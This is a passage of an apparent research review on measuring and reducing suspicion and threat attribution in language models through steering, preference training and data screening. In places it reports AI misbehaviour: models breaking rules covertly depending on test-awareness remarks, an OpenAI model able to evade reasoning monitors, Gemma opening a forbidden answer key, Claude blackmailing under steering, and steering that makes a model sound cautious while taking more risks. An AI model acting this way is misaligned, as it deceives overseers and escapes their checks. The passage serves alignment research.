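Even if reasoning text matches the internal state, it might play no part in the decision. One way to test this is to change the text and let the model continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open reasoning models on 1,157 mathematics, science and logic problems that every model could solve. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points and made one of seven changes, such as inserting a false fact, a wrong step, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of an unrelated line of thought. The model then continued eight times from the altered text.

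In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in most of the eight attempts. After an insertion, they often wrote "Wait" and then identified the problem. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning express doubt. That share rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences.

The most consistently harmful change was a paraphrase that kept the content the same. The paraphrase removed hesitant phrases, and the models then continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. For most models the reasoning became much shorter, and the answers became less accurate. The wording of the reasoning therefore affects the outcome, which would be hard to explain if the text were only a report on a decision made elsewhere.

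Some rechecking is useful, which matters for anyone who wants to reduce hypervigilance. Adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated insertion early in a logic problem raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points. But checking can also be excessive. When another model supplied one correct step, the reasoning of Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew to about five times its original length.

Models would probably not recover as well from an inserted accusation, because a false statement about a two-digit number soon conflicts with the rest of the problem, while there may be nothing in a library's notice to contradict the inserted claim that "the library must have faked this notice."

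There is some evidence that a model's written suspicion of being tested influences what it does next, whatever its activations contained beforehand. The Decoder reports that covert rule-breaking became more common when OpenAI and Apollo Research removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks.

### Steering models that reason

Directions that work in ordinary assistants may not work in models trained to reason. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar used questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as ones that invite people to ignore how common something is. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering along a bias direction moved the share of tempting wrong answers smoothly between 31% and 69%. They repeated the procedure on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with the same architecture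 trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Steering at each of four layers produced only small, irregular changes, and at one of them the share varied over a range of 5 percentage points.

A probe could still detect the bias in the reasoning model's activations, but pushing them along the direction had little effect, as in Wu and Shi's study. Perhaps long reasoning lets a model recover from a push as it recovers from an inserted error. The push may also have been too weak or in the wrong layers, and Liu and Sreedhar do not rule out that better-calibrated steering would work.

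Steering can strongly affect reasoning models, however. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used either prompts or steering to give DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B ten personalities based on the Big Five traits, then made harmful requests. With prompted personalities, the DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers to 17.9% of the requests and QwQ to 15.2%. With steering, QwQ's rate was 9.3% and hardly depended on the personality. The DeepSeek model's rate ranged from 5.6% to 60.0%, and was highest for the personality that was both conscientious and agreeable.

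The neutral personality already had a rate of 28.8% in the steered DeepSeek runs. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the high steering strength, although a personality with no high or low traits would seem to have no vector to add. The paradox doesn't depend on that strength alone. In a smaller test at a quarter of the strength, the conscientious and agreeable model still gave unsafe answers 51% of the time, compared with 34% for a careless one.

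Li, Yang and colleagues also searched the reasoning for phrases that recall a rule, correct a mistake or justify complying. Under steering, both models wrote many more justifications, but QwQ kept more of the rules and corrections than the other model and complied less often. So the steering left traces in the text, but a keyword search can't show whether a reader could tell from them which trait had changed. It would be worth testing this with a judge model.

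In the same study, prompting and steering produced quite different results in the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B assistant. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Personality | Set by prompt | Set by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7% | 81.8% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% |
| Low neuroticism | 5.9% | 62.5% |

Neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, was the only trait whose direction partly aligned with the refusal direction in this model. Steering the model to be calmer also pushed it away from refusing. Subtracting a suspicion direction could have the same side effect, much as subtracting "nervous" made Claude more willing to blackmail. A model prompted to be suspicious also may not be in the same internal state as one steered to be suspicious. In the later layers, prompted and steered activations had cosine similarities of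 only 0.11 to 0.20.

### Four combinations of text and activations

A study of suspicion should record both the model's text and its activations, since the two can disagree. In the table, a projection is "high" if it is above the usual range for similar but unsuspicious material and its direction has passed the checks described earlier.

| Reasoning text | Projection | Possible explanations | What it would justify |
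|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | High | The model is suspicious, or it is writing a suspicious character | Checking whether the facts support the suspicion and, if they don't, testing whether a lower projection removes it |
| Suspicious | Normal | The model is quoting someone or mentioning a possibility it doesn't rely on, or the direction misses this kind of suspicion | Checking whether the answer depends on the accusation, and testing the direction on similar text |
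| Calm | High | The model has an unstated suspicion, the document is about suspicion, or the direction is too broad | Looking for effects on behaviour before calling the suspicion hidden |
| Calm | Normal | The model isn't suspicious, or both methods missed it | Modest confidence, depending on how often the methods catch known cases |

Calm text with a high projection is the easiest combination to over-interpret. For example, a model might calmly summarise a library's notice about its opening hours while its projection onto threat attribution is high. The researcher could first replace the notice with one that doesn't mention theft, security cameras or anything else that might activate the concept. If the projection stays high, the researcher could then lower it and compare the summaries. If lowering it removes advice to phone the library and confirm the notice is genuine, that would suggest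 an unstated suspicion had been affecting the answer. If nothing changes, the projection may have had no influence on this task.

When a model's text and activations both look calm, the text's value as evidence depends on how much of its reasoning that model tends to write down. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that models in the class of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, could evade monitors that read their reasoning. This finding came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors, and OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

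Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor on OpenAI's standard tests. According to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. These tests concern misbehaviour, not suspicion, but if Astra also writes less about its suspicions, a low count of suspicious remarks would be weaker evidence of low suspicion in Astra than in an older model.

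Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models do most of their reasoning without writing it down. Looping would also make activations harder to read, because a layer would have a different activation on each pass. A researcher would have to decide which pass to measure and check whether a direction found on one pass still works on the next.

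## Trials of methods for reducing a disposition

Developers can try to reduce an unwanted disposition by screening the data before training, intervening during training, training the finished model further, or changing its activations whenever it runs. The trials with the most detailed results studied related traits such as dishonesty, coldness, sycophancy and frustration. None of them measured threat attribution, hypervigilance or weakened reality-testing.

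### While the model runs

Herbster and colleagues compared constant steering, which changes every activation by the same amount, with two conditional methods, which change an activation only if its projection is on the wrong side of a threshold. They used system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model misbehave. In one test, the model plays an agent that has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and has instructions to deflect when the affected user asks about the mistake. In the other, the prompt makes the model dismissive towards people in distress.

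The two conditional methods change an activation only if it lies beyond a threshold, which comes from a classifier that separates the activations of good and bad responses. Steer-to-target moves all such activations to one fixed projection. Steer-to-mirror reflects each one across the threshold, so an activation just beyond it barely moves.

In the toy model from earlier, a threshold halfway between the innocent mean (1.1) and the hostile mean (3.6) would be 2.35. The café activation, at 2.2, is below the threshold and would not change. An activation of 3 is 0.65 above it. Constant subtraction of one unit would move that activation to 2, steer-to-target would move it to 1.1 if the target were the innocent mean, and plain reflection across the threshold would move it to 1.7.

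The table gives the results for Llama. A judge model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Condition | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 82.2 | 81 | 82.2 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Constant | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
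| Steer-to-target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Steer-to-mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Steer-to-mirror recovered 55% of the lost honesty and 82% of the lost compassion, and it reduced general ability only slightly. Constant steering recovered more of both but lowered MMLU scores by 13 and 7 points. The ranking differed in Qwen, where constant steering restored honesty best (80, against 66 and 54) and compassion worst.

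Surprisingly, steer-to-target lost 16 points under honesty steering, although it should leave good activations alone. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the threshold's position. In Llama, ordinary text such as exam questions projects close to or beyond the honesty threshold, so the method kept correcting text that needed no correction. A threshold for suspicion could fail in the same way on server logs or detective stories. Anyone choosing one should first measure projections on ordinary text, including text about real danger.

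The best settings for steer-to-target and steer-to-mirror were also the highest tried. For honesty, steer-to-target used a target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest mean (measured across whole responses, which vary less than single tokens). Steer-to-mirror moved each activation it changed by eight times its distance from the threshold, whereas a plain reflection moves it by twice that distance. In the toy model, this would move the activation at 3 to −2.2. The conditional methods therefore change only some activations, but they change those by large amounts.

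Steer-to-target raised honesty to 77 when applied to both the prompt and the response, but only to 42 when applied to the response alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the bad instruction in the prompt as the model reads it. A model that is suspicious because of its training has no such instruction to weaken, so steering might help it less.

The misaligned Llama model described earlier is a more relevant case. Steering at runtime fully restored its honesty score, but the model still gave misaligned answers to 24.2% or 20.8% of general questions, depending on the steering method. The rate was 40.7% without steering and zero before the fine-tuning.

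Constant steering also made replies more repetitive in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassionate support, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%, while it stayed stable with steer-to-mirror. An assistant that repeats the same calming statements could still score well on a test that only counts accusations.

A loss of ability can also look like success. Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors win by lying to the rest of the crew. The crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with steer-to-target and to 80% with steer-to-mirror. They attribute the increase to honesty because they believe the conditional methods don't reduce ability. But steer-to-target lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, so the crew may have won some of those games because the impostors played badly. The 80% win rate with steer-to-mirror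 is better evidence of honesty. Likewise, a steered model might stop suspecting people because it has become worse at working out what they are doing.

Conditional steering can work where constant steering fails. Valentino, Kim and Dalal (2026), in *Mitigating content effects on reasoning in language models through fine-grained activation steering*, tried to stop models from accepting a faulty argument because its conclusion is plausible, such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." Constant steering did not correct every model. On models that had not responded, a method that sets the steering for each input by comparing it with similar examples improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. This bias partly resembles weakened reality-testing, since a conclusion's plausibility overrides what follows from the evidence. But the models only had to judge an argument,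 not give up a belief.

### During training

Anthropic describes how researchers compared suppressing a trait after training with preventing it. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that induces evil, sycophancy and hallucination. One dataset consists of wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a model trained on it showed all three traits.

Subtracting the persona vector for an unwanted trait after training effectively reversed the changes, but it also lowered MMLU scores. A preventive method, adding the same vector only during training, also limited the traits and caused little or no loss on MMLU.

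Making a model more suspicious during training could leave it less suspicious afterwards, though this seems odd. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on customer-service conversations, many of which happen to blame missing parcels on thieving neighbours. Before training, the assistant's projection onto the hostility direction is 1.1 when it reads about a missing parcel, but the training answers would be most likely at a projection of 3.6. Training changes the weights to make those answers more likely, which raises the projection towards 3.6. The increase remains after training because it is part of the weights.

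Now suppose the developer adds 2 units of the direction throughout training. The projection starts at 3.1, and the weights only have to supply the remaining 0.5. If *a* is the projection the weights produce, *s* is the amount added and *t* is the value that best fits the data, a simple version of the training error is

(*a* + *s* − *t*)²

Its slope with respect to *a* is 2(*a* + *s* − *t*), which is zero when *a* = *t* − *s*. Training therefore stops changing *a* at 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. Once the developer removes the added vector, the assistant's projection is 1.6, whereas ordinary training would have left it at 3.6.

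By the same formula, adding too much could leave the assistant less suspicious than it was before training, and possibly naive. If the developer adds 4 units, the weights learn to compensate for the excess, and *a* ends at −0.4. The right amount depends on the data, which the developer may not know well.

The argument also covers only the part of the change along the added direction. A real model can fit its data in many ways, so it could still learn a separate habit of blaming neighbours for lost parcels. The published MMLU results do not show whether this happens. Training on Milano and Marocco's data reliably makes models suspicious, so the data would make a good test. A researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model on these data, add a threat-attribution direction to one during training, and compare how often each copy gives hostile explanations in its own words.

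Inoculation prompting is a related method that uses an instruction instead of a vector. The training prompt states that a bad behaviour is acceptable. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models whose prompts permitted cheating still learned to cheat, but no longer went on to sabotage or to cooperate with malicious users. The proposed explanation is that cheating with permission does not imply a bad character. For suspicion, the prompt might state that the user has asked for the most hostile explanation. Like preventative steering, this would help only against suspicion the model has not yet learned.

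### Screening the training data

A direction can also help to find harmful data before training starts. "Persona Vectors" uses a measure called the projection difference to estimate how much each example would strengthen a trait. This is the training answer's projection onto the trait's direction minus the projection of the model's own answer. If a training answer about a missing parcel projects to 3.0 on the hostility direction and the model's own answer projects to 1.2, the example has an estimated push of 1.8 towards hostility. Even a very hostile example would have little effect if the model already answers that way.

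The measure was applied to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Models trained on the examples with the highest values showed more evil, sycophancy or hallucination than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest values typically showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Unexpectedly, the remaining examples included requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

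A screen for suspicion might similarly pick out examples that accuse nobody, and warnings about real scams, which a developer would want to keep. In Google DeepMind's experiment on date confusion, replacing responses worked far better than deleting prompts, so deletion is not always the best way to handle a bad example. A trial could screen a dataset for hostile explanations and compare deleting the flagged responses with rewriting them.

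### Further training on better responses

Further training may remove a disposition from a finished model. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried this in *Gemma Needs Help* with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which produces increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting its answers, at the extreme writing broken sentences with rows of crying emojis. They gave models impossible number puzzles, factual questions and ordinary requests, then told them that each answer was wrong. A judge model scored frustration from 0 to 10. In the longest test, which had eight turns, over 70% of Gemma's conversations reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

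Gemma's tendency to produce frustrated text seems to come mostly from its assistant training. When given the neutral opening of a reply to continue, the finished model produced highly frustrated text in 6% of cases, compared with 2% for the version before assistant training. In Qwen and OLMo, assistant training made frustrated text less common.

Soligo and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of training on pairs of responses. They collected 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, each with one calm and one frustrated reply to the same puzzle. DPO increases the following margin, where "old" means the model before this training and "new" means the model being trained:

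margin = log( *P*new(calm) / *P*old(calm) ) − log( *P*new(frustrated) / *P*old(frustrated) )

If training doubles the probability of the calm reply and halves that of the frustrated reply, the margin is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. If it doubles both, the margin is 0, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the two replies.

The average share of highly frustrated responses across the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell on factual questions and ordinary requests, although every training pair was about a puzzle. Scores did not fall on benchmarks of mathematics, science, general reasoning, common misconceptions and emotional understanding. Nearly nine in ten of the frustrated training replies scored only 3 or 4 for frustration, so fairly mild examples were enough to prevent extreme responses.

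Simpler methods did worse. Reassuring prompts left 10.5% of responses highly frustrated in three-turn conversations. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate calm replies, did not reduce frustration, and one version slightly increased it. Soligo and colleagues suggest that this training made the replies wordier, which left more room for emotion. The calm replies may also have been poor examples to imitate. One that received the best possible score of 0 contains the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model such apologies along with the rest of the reply, whereas DPO mainly teaches it how the calm reply differs from the frustrated one.

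The trained model still recovered poorly. When it had to continue an already extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more, about the same as for Gemma before assistant training. A model trained this way against threat attribution might rarely make the first accusation but readily continue one already in the conversation. Tests should therefore also include conversations in which the assistant has already accused someone.

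There is some evidence that DPO changed more than Gemma's wording. Retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as retraining every layer, but retraining from layer 40 onwards did not work. Readings from the middle layers also showed less negative emotion, even when the model processed text expressing frustration.

For threat attribution, the preferred replies should fit the evidence, not just sound calm. If a user writes that their landlord entered the flat while they were out, the preferred reply would ask whether there was a notice or an urgent repair, and the rejected one would say that the landlord is spying on them. In a second pair, the landlord has admitted entering to read the user's letters. The preferred reply should say plainly that this was a deliberate intrusion, and the rejected one should call it a misunderstanding. Without pairs like the second, the model could increase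 the margin between preferred and rejected replies by never expressing suspicion.

Jhaveri and colleagues show how much the choice of examples matters. They also used Gemma 3 27B, and tested whether rejection leads to rule-breaking. When it had the chance, the model broke a rule in 64.7% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49.2% after seven neutral turns. Nearly all of the increase came from the model opening a forbidden answer key.

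Their main intervention was to fine-tune the model on 6,000 of its own correct, calmly narrated solutions to mathematics problems and 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. They varied the tone and left out the error-fixing episodes in one version. They also tried training a joyful character and using invented documents that present failure more positively. The table compares each trained model with the original on the same conversations, in which a user has rejected seven answers. The last column comes from a separate test of repairing faulty calculations.

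| Further training | Change in frustration (0–10) | Change in rule-breaking | Change in errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with error-fixing | −1.47 | −18.5 points | +3.3 to +5.5 points |
| Neutral narration with error-fixing | −0.68 | −16.3 points | about the same |
| Calm narration alone | −0.77 | −11.7 points | −2.0 to −3.2 points |
| Joyful character | −2.02 | −29.2 points | −5.2 points |
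| Documents about failure | −1.19 | −39.1 points | −22.7 points |

The two methods that reduced rule-breaking most also did the most damage to error correction. In another test, the model with the joyful character caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original model. A model that is less troubled by failure may also be less likely to notice it. The error-fixing episodes prevented this loss, so they are probably the most useful part of the study for work on hypervigilance. Training against needless checks should likewise include cases in which a check finds a real danger and the model deals with it.

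Most of the fall in rule-breaking also appeared after neutral conversations, so the narrations seem to have made the model generally more obedient. Only the joyful character and the documents clearly reduced the extra rule-breaking that rejection causes. The study covers one model, and Jhaveri and colleagues trained only the narration versions more than once, so small differences in the table may not replicate.

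It isn't clear why supervised fine-tuning worked here but failed for Soligo and colleagues, though the training examples were very different. One study used calm replies to users who had rejected an answer, while the other used successful solutions with no angry user.

### Side effects on other behaviours

The trials so far mostly used tests of ability to look for side effects. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked much more widely, measuring behaviour on 17 datasets. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, aiming to reduce hallucination, reduce bias, or make the models answer harmful requests.

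They measure side effects by "entanglement", the square root of the average squared change on all the tests that the steering did not target. If steering changed three such tests by +3, −4 and 0 points, the entanglement would be √((9 + 16 + 0) / 3), or about 2.9. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, but the result doesn't show whether a change was for the better.

Reasoning ability hardly changed, with an average entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to keep the user talking, changed the most, along with moral and political judgements. The worst loss on a social behaviour was 76%. A trial that checked only reasoning would have missed most of these changes. Siu and colleagues screened their settings by how much each altered predictions on ordinary prompts, which may explain why the effect on reasoning was small here when Llama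 lost 16 points in the honesty experiment.

Steering only under a condition did not always prevent side effects. When Siu and colleagues conditionally steered Llama to stop contradicting the information in its prompt, it became more willing to answer harmful requests, much more biased and worse at moral judgements. Side effects also differed between models, with steering against this kind of hallucination moving Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A suspicion vector that is harmless in one model could therefore have harmful side effects in another.

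Training can also have unexpected side effects. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing models' claims to be conscious through safety training also makes them attribute less of a mind to animals and objects. They asked three small open models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much various things have mental properties such as consciousness or intentions. They then asked again after ablating the refusal direction or adding a direction for claiming to be conscious.

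| What the model rated | People's ratings | Ordinary model | Refusal direction ablated | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Natural things such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| The model itself | – | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |

The ratings clearly move together, so an attempt to change only what a model says about itself may also change how it rates other things. The comparison with people gives less support to the idea that safety training distorts models' views of other things. The ordinary model's rating was well below the human one only for animals. For chatbots, natural things and technology, its ratings were already close to people's, and both interventions moved them much further away.

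The ratings also don't measure the effect of safety training directly, because ablating the refusal direction in a finished model is not the same as undoing its safety training. A model that no longer refuses may just agree more readily with strange claims. Kim and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B before and after its assistant training. The angle between the direction for safe responses and the direction for attributing minds grew from 100° to 110°, so the two became more opposed. This evidence is more direct, but assistant training teaches much besides safety.

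The study is relevant to threat attribution because judging someone hostile also involves attributing a mental state to them. A model trained to attribute less malice might attribute fewer intentions of any kind. For example, it might describe a neighbour who secretly cleared the snow from your path as someone who happened to be shovelling. Standard tests of reasoning about other minds may not detect this change, since scores on them stayed about the same when Kim and colleagues ablated the refusal direction. A trial should therefore include kind acts as well as accidental, ambiguous and deliberately hostile ones.

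### The methods compared

A "no" in the last column applies only to the trials named in that row. Other researchers may have tried the method on one of the three dispositions.

| Method | What it needs | What researchers tested it on | Tried on the three dispositions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering | A direction, and access to activations whenever the model runs | Dishonesty and dismissiveness (Herbster and colleagues); hallucination and bias (Siu and colleagues) | No. Mai and colleagues' steering against seeing connections in ambiguous events is the closest. |
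| Conditional steering | The same, plus a threshold or similar examples | Dishonesty and dismissiveness (Herbster and colleagues); accepting plausible but faulty arguments (Valentino and colleagues) | No |
| Activation capping | A direction and its normal range | Drift from the assistant character, and jailbreaks (Lu and colleagues) | Not directly. In one replayed conversation, it stopped a model from reinforcing a user's delusion. |
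| Preventative steering | A direction, and control over training | Evil, sycophancy and hallucination (Anthropic) | No |
| Data screening | A direction, and the training data | Evil, sycophancy and hallucination (Anthropic) | No |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse responses, and access to the weights | Frustration, with further tests of fear, anger and depression (Soligo and colleagues) | No |
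| Fine-tuning on narrated solutions | Correct solutions, examples of fixing errors, and access to the weights | Frustration and rule-breaking (Jhaveri and colleagues) | No |

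## What reduction leaves unaddressed

A model may become less suspicious without getting better at telling threats from harmless events. Suppose an assistant reads 1,100 messages sent to a company, of which 100 are hostile and 1,000 are harmless, and flags the ones it considers hostile. A developer runs the assistant on all of them, then subtracts a suspicion direction and runs it again.

| | Hostile messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Messages judged correctly |
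|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 90 of 100 | 200 of 1,000 | 81% |
| After steering | 60 of 100 | 30 of 1,000 | 94% |

The steered assistant makes 170 fewer false accusations but misses 40 hostile messages instead of 10. Overall accuracy hides the extra misses because most messages are harmless, and an assistant that flagged nothing would still be right 91% of the time. Real data can be even more lopsided. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses a public collection of attempted attacks on an email assistant, of which 0.814% fully succeeded in one phase and 0.337% in the other, so a detector that never predicted success would be more than 99% accurate.

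### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between an observer's ability to tell two kinds of event apart and its readiness to raise an alarm. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention in people, gives a short introduction. Here, each message contains some amount of evidence of hostility. Hostile messages contain more on average, but the two groups overlap, so the observer sets a threshold and flags every message above it.

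Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means that the observer flags readily. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, where *H* is the share of hostile messages flagged and *F* the share of harmless ones:

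*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ · (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.2) is −0.842. Before steering, *d′* is 1.282 + 0.842 = 2.12 and *c* is −½ · (1.282 − 0.842) = −0.22. After steering, *H* is 0.6 and *F* is 0.03, which gives a *d′* of 0.253 + 1.881 = 2.13 and a *c* of −½ · (0.253 − 1.881) = 0.81. The assistant still distinguishes hostile messages from harmless ones about as well as before, but it flags a message only on stronger evidence.

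The developer has removed 170 false alarms and added 30 misses, which is an improvement only if a miss does less than about 5.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true for an assistant that gives advice about cafés, but if an agent pays invoices, one forged invoice could cost more than hundreds of needless checks.

False alarms also stop agents from completing harmless tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested separate programs that scan what an agent reads for hidden instructions. One of them, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in one benchmark, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Moving the threshold therefore can't solve the problem for an agent that handles untrusted content, because any change that lets fewer attacks through also stops more of the agent's work. Reducing both errors requires a higher *d′*, which means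 separating hostile content from harmless content more accurately. If the email assistant flagged 90 hostile messages and only 30 harmless ones, its *d′* would be 3.16.

Dong and colleagues provide evidence that steering mainly moves the threshold, although they studied a different judgement, whether a situation calls for action. They found a direction from models' own answers to questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room, then added it while five models decided whether to call a software tool. With the direction added, Mistral-Small-24B called the tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%, its threshold *c* fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. Accuracy changed by at most 4 points in each of the five models.

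The researchers used only steering strengths that kept *d′* within 25% of its original value, so this experiment can't show that steering always preserves sensitivity. More convincing evidence comes from a further experiment, in which they trained four models, each to imitate a steered copy of itself. This moved the threshold without steering at runtime. On outside benchmarks, a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the threshold stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

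Training on correct answers raised sensitivity, and accuracy on unseen questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points. The gain did not carry over to the outside benchmarks, so a model that learns to recognise parcel theft may not get better at recognising forged invoices.

A model sometimes has the information it needs but doesn't use it in its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on the activations separated the two groups well, but the models' answers often rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts, a reversal that no choice of threshold can correct. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's training data improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but reversed them on chat messages. A trial should therefore report sensitivity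 separately for each type of material.

In people too, excess suspicion may involve more than the threshold. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* found that people more prone to psychosis had somewhat lower sensitivity (*d′*) in two perceptual tasks. Neither task involved threats, so the parallel is loose.

### What a model says and what it does

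A questionnaire is a quick way to check whether a reduction worked, but a model's answers may change while its behaviour stays the same. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this for risk-taking, a trait not particularly connected with suspicion. They extracted directions in nine ways from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3.

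They measured behaviour with two games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon and chooses how far to pursue a reward at the risk of losing it. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one on general personality and the other on willingness to take particular risks. Each model played the games and answered the questionnaires in separate sessions, so that its answers could not influence its choices. They applied the same direction at matched strengths in both.

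The researchers also steered each model with eight random directions. They counted an effect as clear if it went the intended way and lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. Each case in the table is one combination of method, model and test.

| Source of the direction | Methods | Clear effects on behaviour | Clear effects on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
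| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 2 | 11 of 16 cases | 24 of 32 cases |
| The model's own choices in a game | 2 | 16 of 16 cases | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a personality that tends to take risks | 5 | 0 of 40 cases | 31 of 40 cases |

The persona-vector recipe from Chen and colleagues, the obvious choice for threat attribution, is one of the five description-based methods. The directions from these methods made models call themselves risk-takers but had no clear effect on how they played, even at eight times the main strength.

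Instructions appear to affect both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from superficial cues. One instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, which could simply make it favour large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for cues of this sort, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for directions from the model's own choices. The choice-based directions kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they hardly represent a general appetite for risk.

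The directions for behaviour and for self-report were largely separate. After the researchers removed what the behaviour directions shared with the self-report directions, the behaviour directions kept at least 92% of their effect. When they combined one direction of each type, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report part, one rose while the other fell in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model sound cautious while it takes more risks.

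The separation may not be complete. Ablating directions throughout the model weakened the effects much more than removing them only from the steering vector, which suggests that later layers process both in partly the same way. But ablation can also disrupt how a model produces any answer. The study covers one trait and single decisions rather than long tasks. Directions derived from text do sometimes change behaviour. Emotion vectors derived from stories changed how often Claude chose blackmail, and Berg and Lulla's features, selected from questionnaire answers, changed choices in short scenarios.

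Even so, a reduction shown only by questionnaire should count as a change in the model's answers about itself. If steering lowered the suspicious Llama model's score on Milano and Marocco's paranoia questionnaire, the model might still refuse to open a harmless attachment. Its behaviour could also improve while its score stayed the same. To find a direction for behaviour, a researcher could split ambiguous events by whether the model attributed them to hostile intent, then contrast its activations on the two groups. Given the 7% transfer between games, the researcher should test that direction on a different task before calling it a disposition.

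### Missing facts and training that rewards suspicion

Steering also does something different from giving a model evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and steered it towards or away from that persona at the same time. A simple formula predicted how often the model would answer in character:

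log-odds = *b* + *a* · *m* + *γ* · *N*^(1−*α*)

Here *b* is the model's starting tendency, *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of examples, and *a*, *γ* and *α* are constants fitted to the data. Across five personas, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Steering adds the same amount regardless of the input, like a change in prior belief, while each example adds evidence.

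A constant shift in log-odds moves the threshold but does not change sensitivity. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, raising *c* from −0.22 to 0.81 in the email example corresponds to lowering the log-odds of "hostile" by about 2.2 for every message, including those from real attackers.

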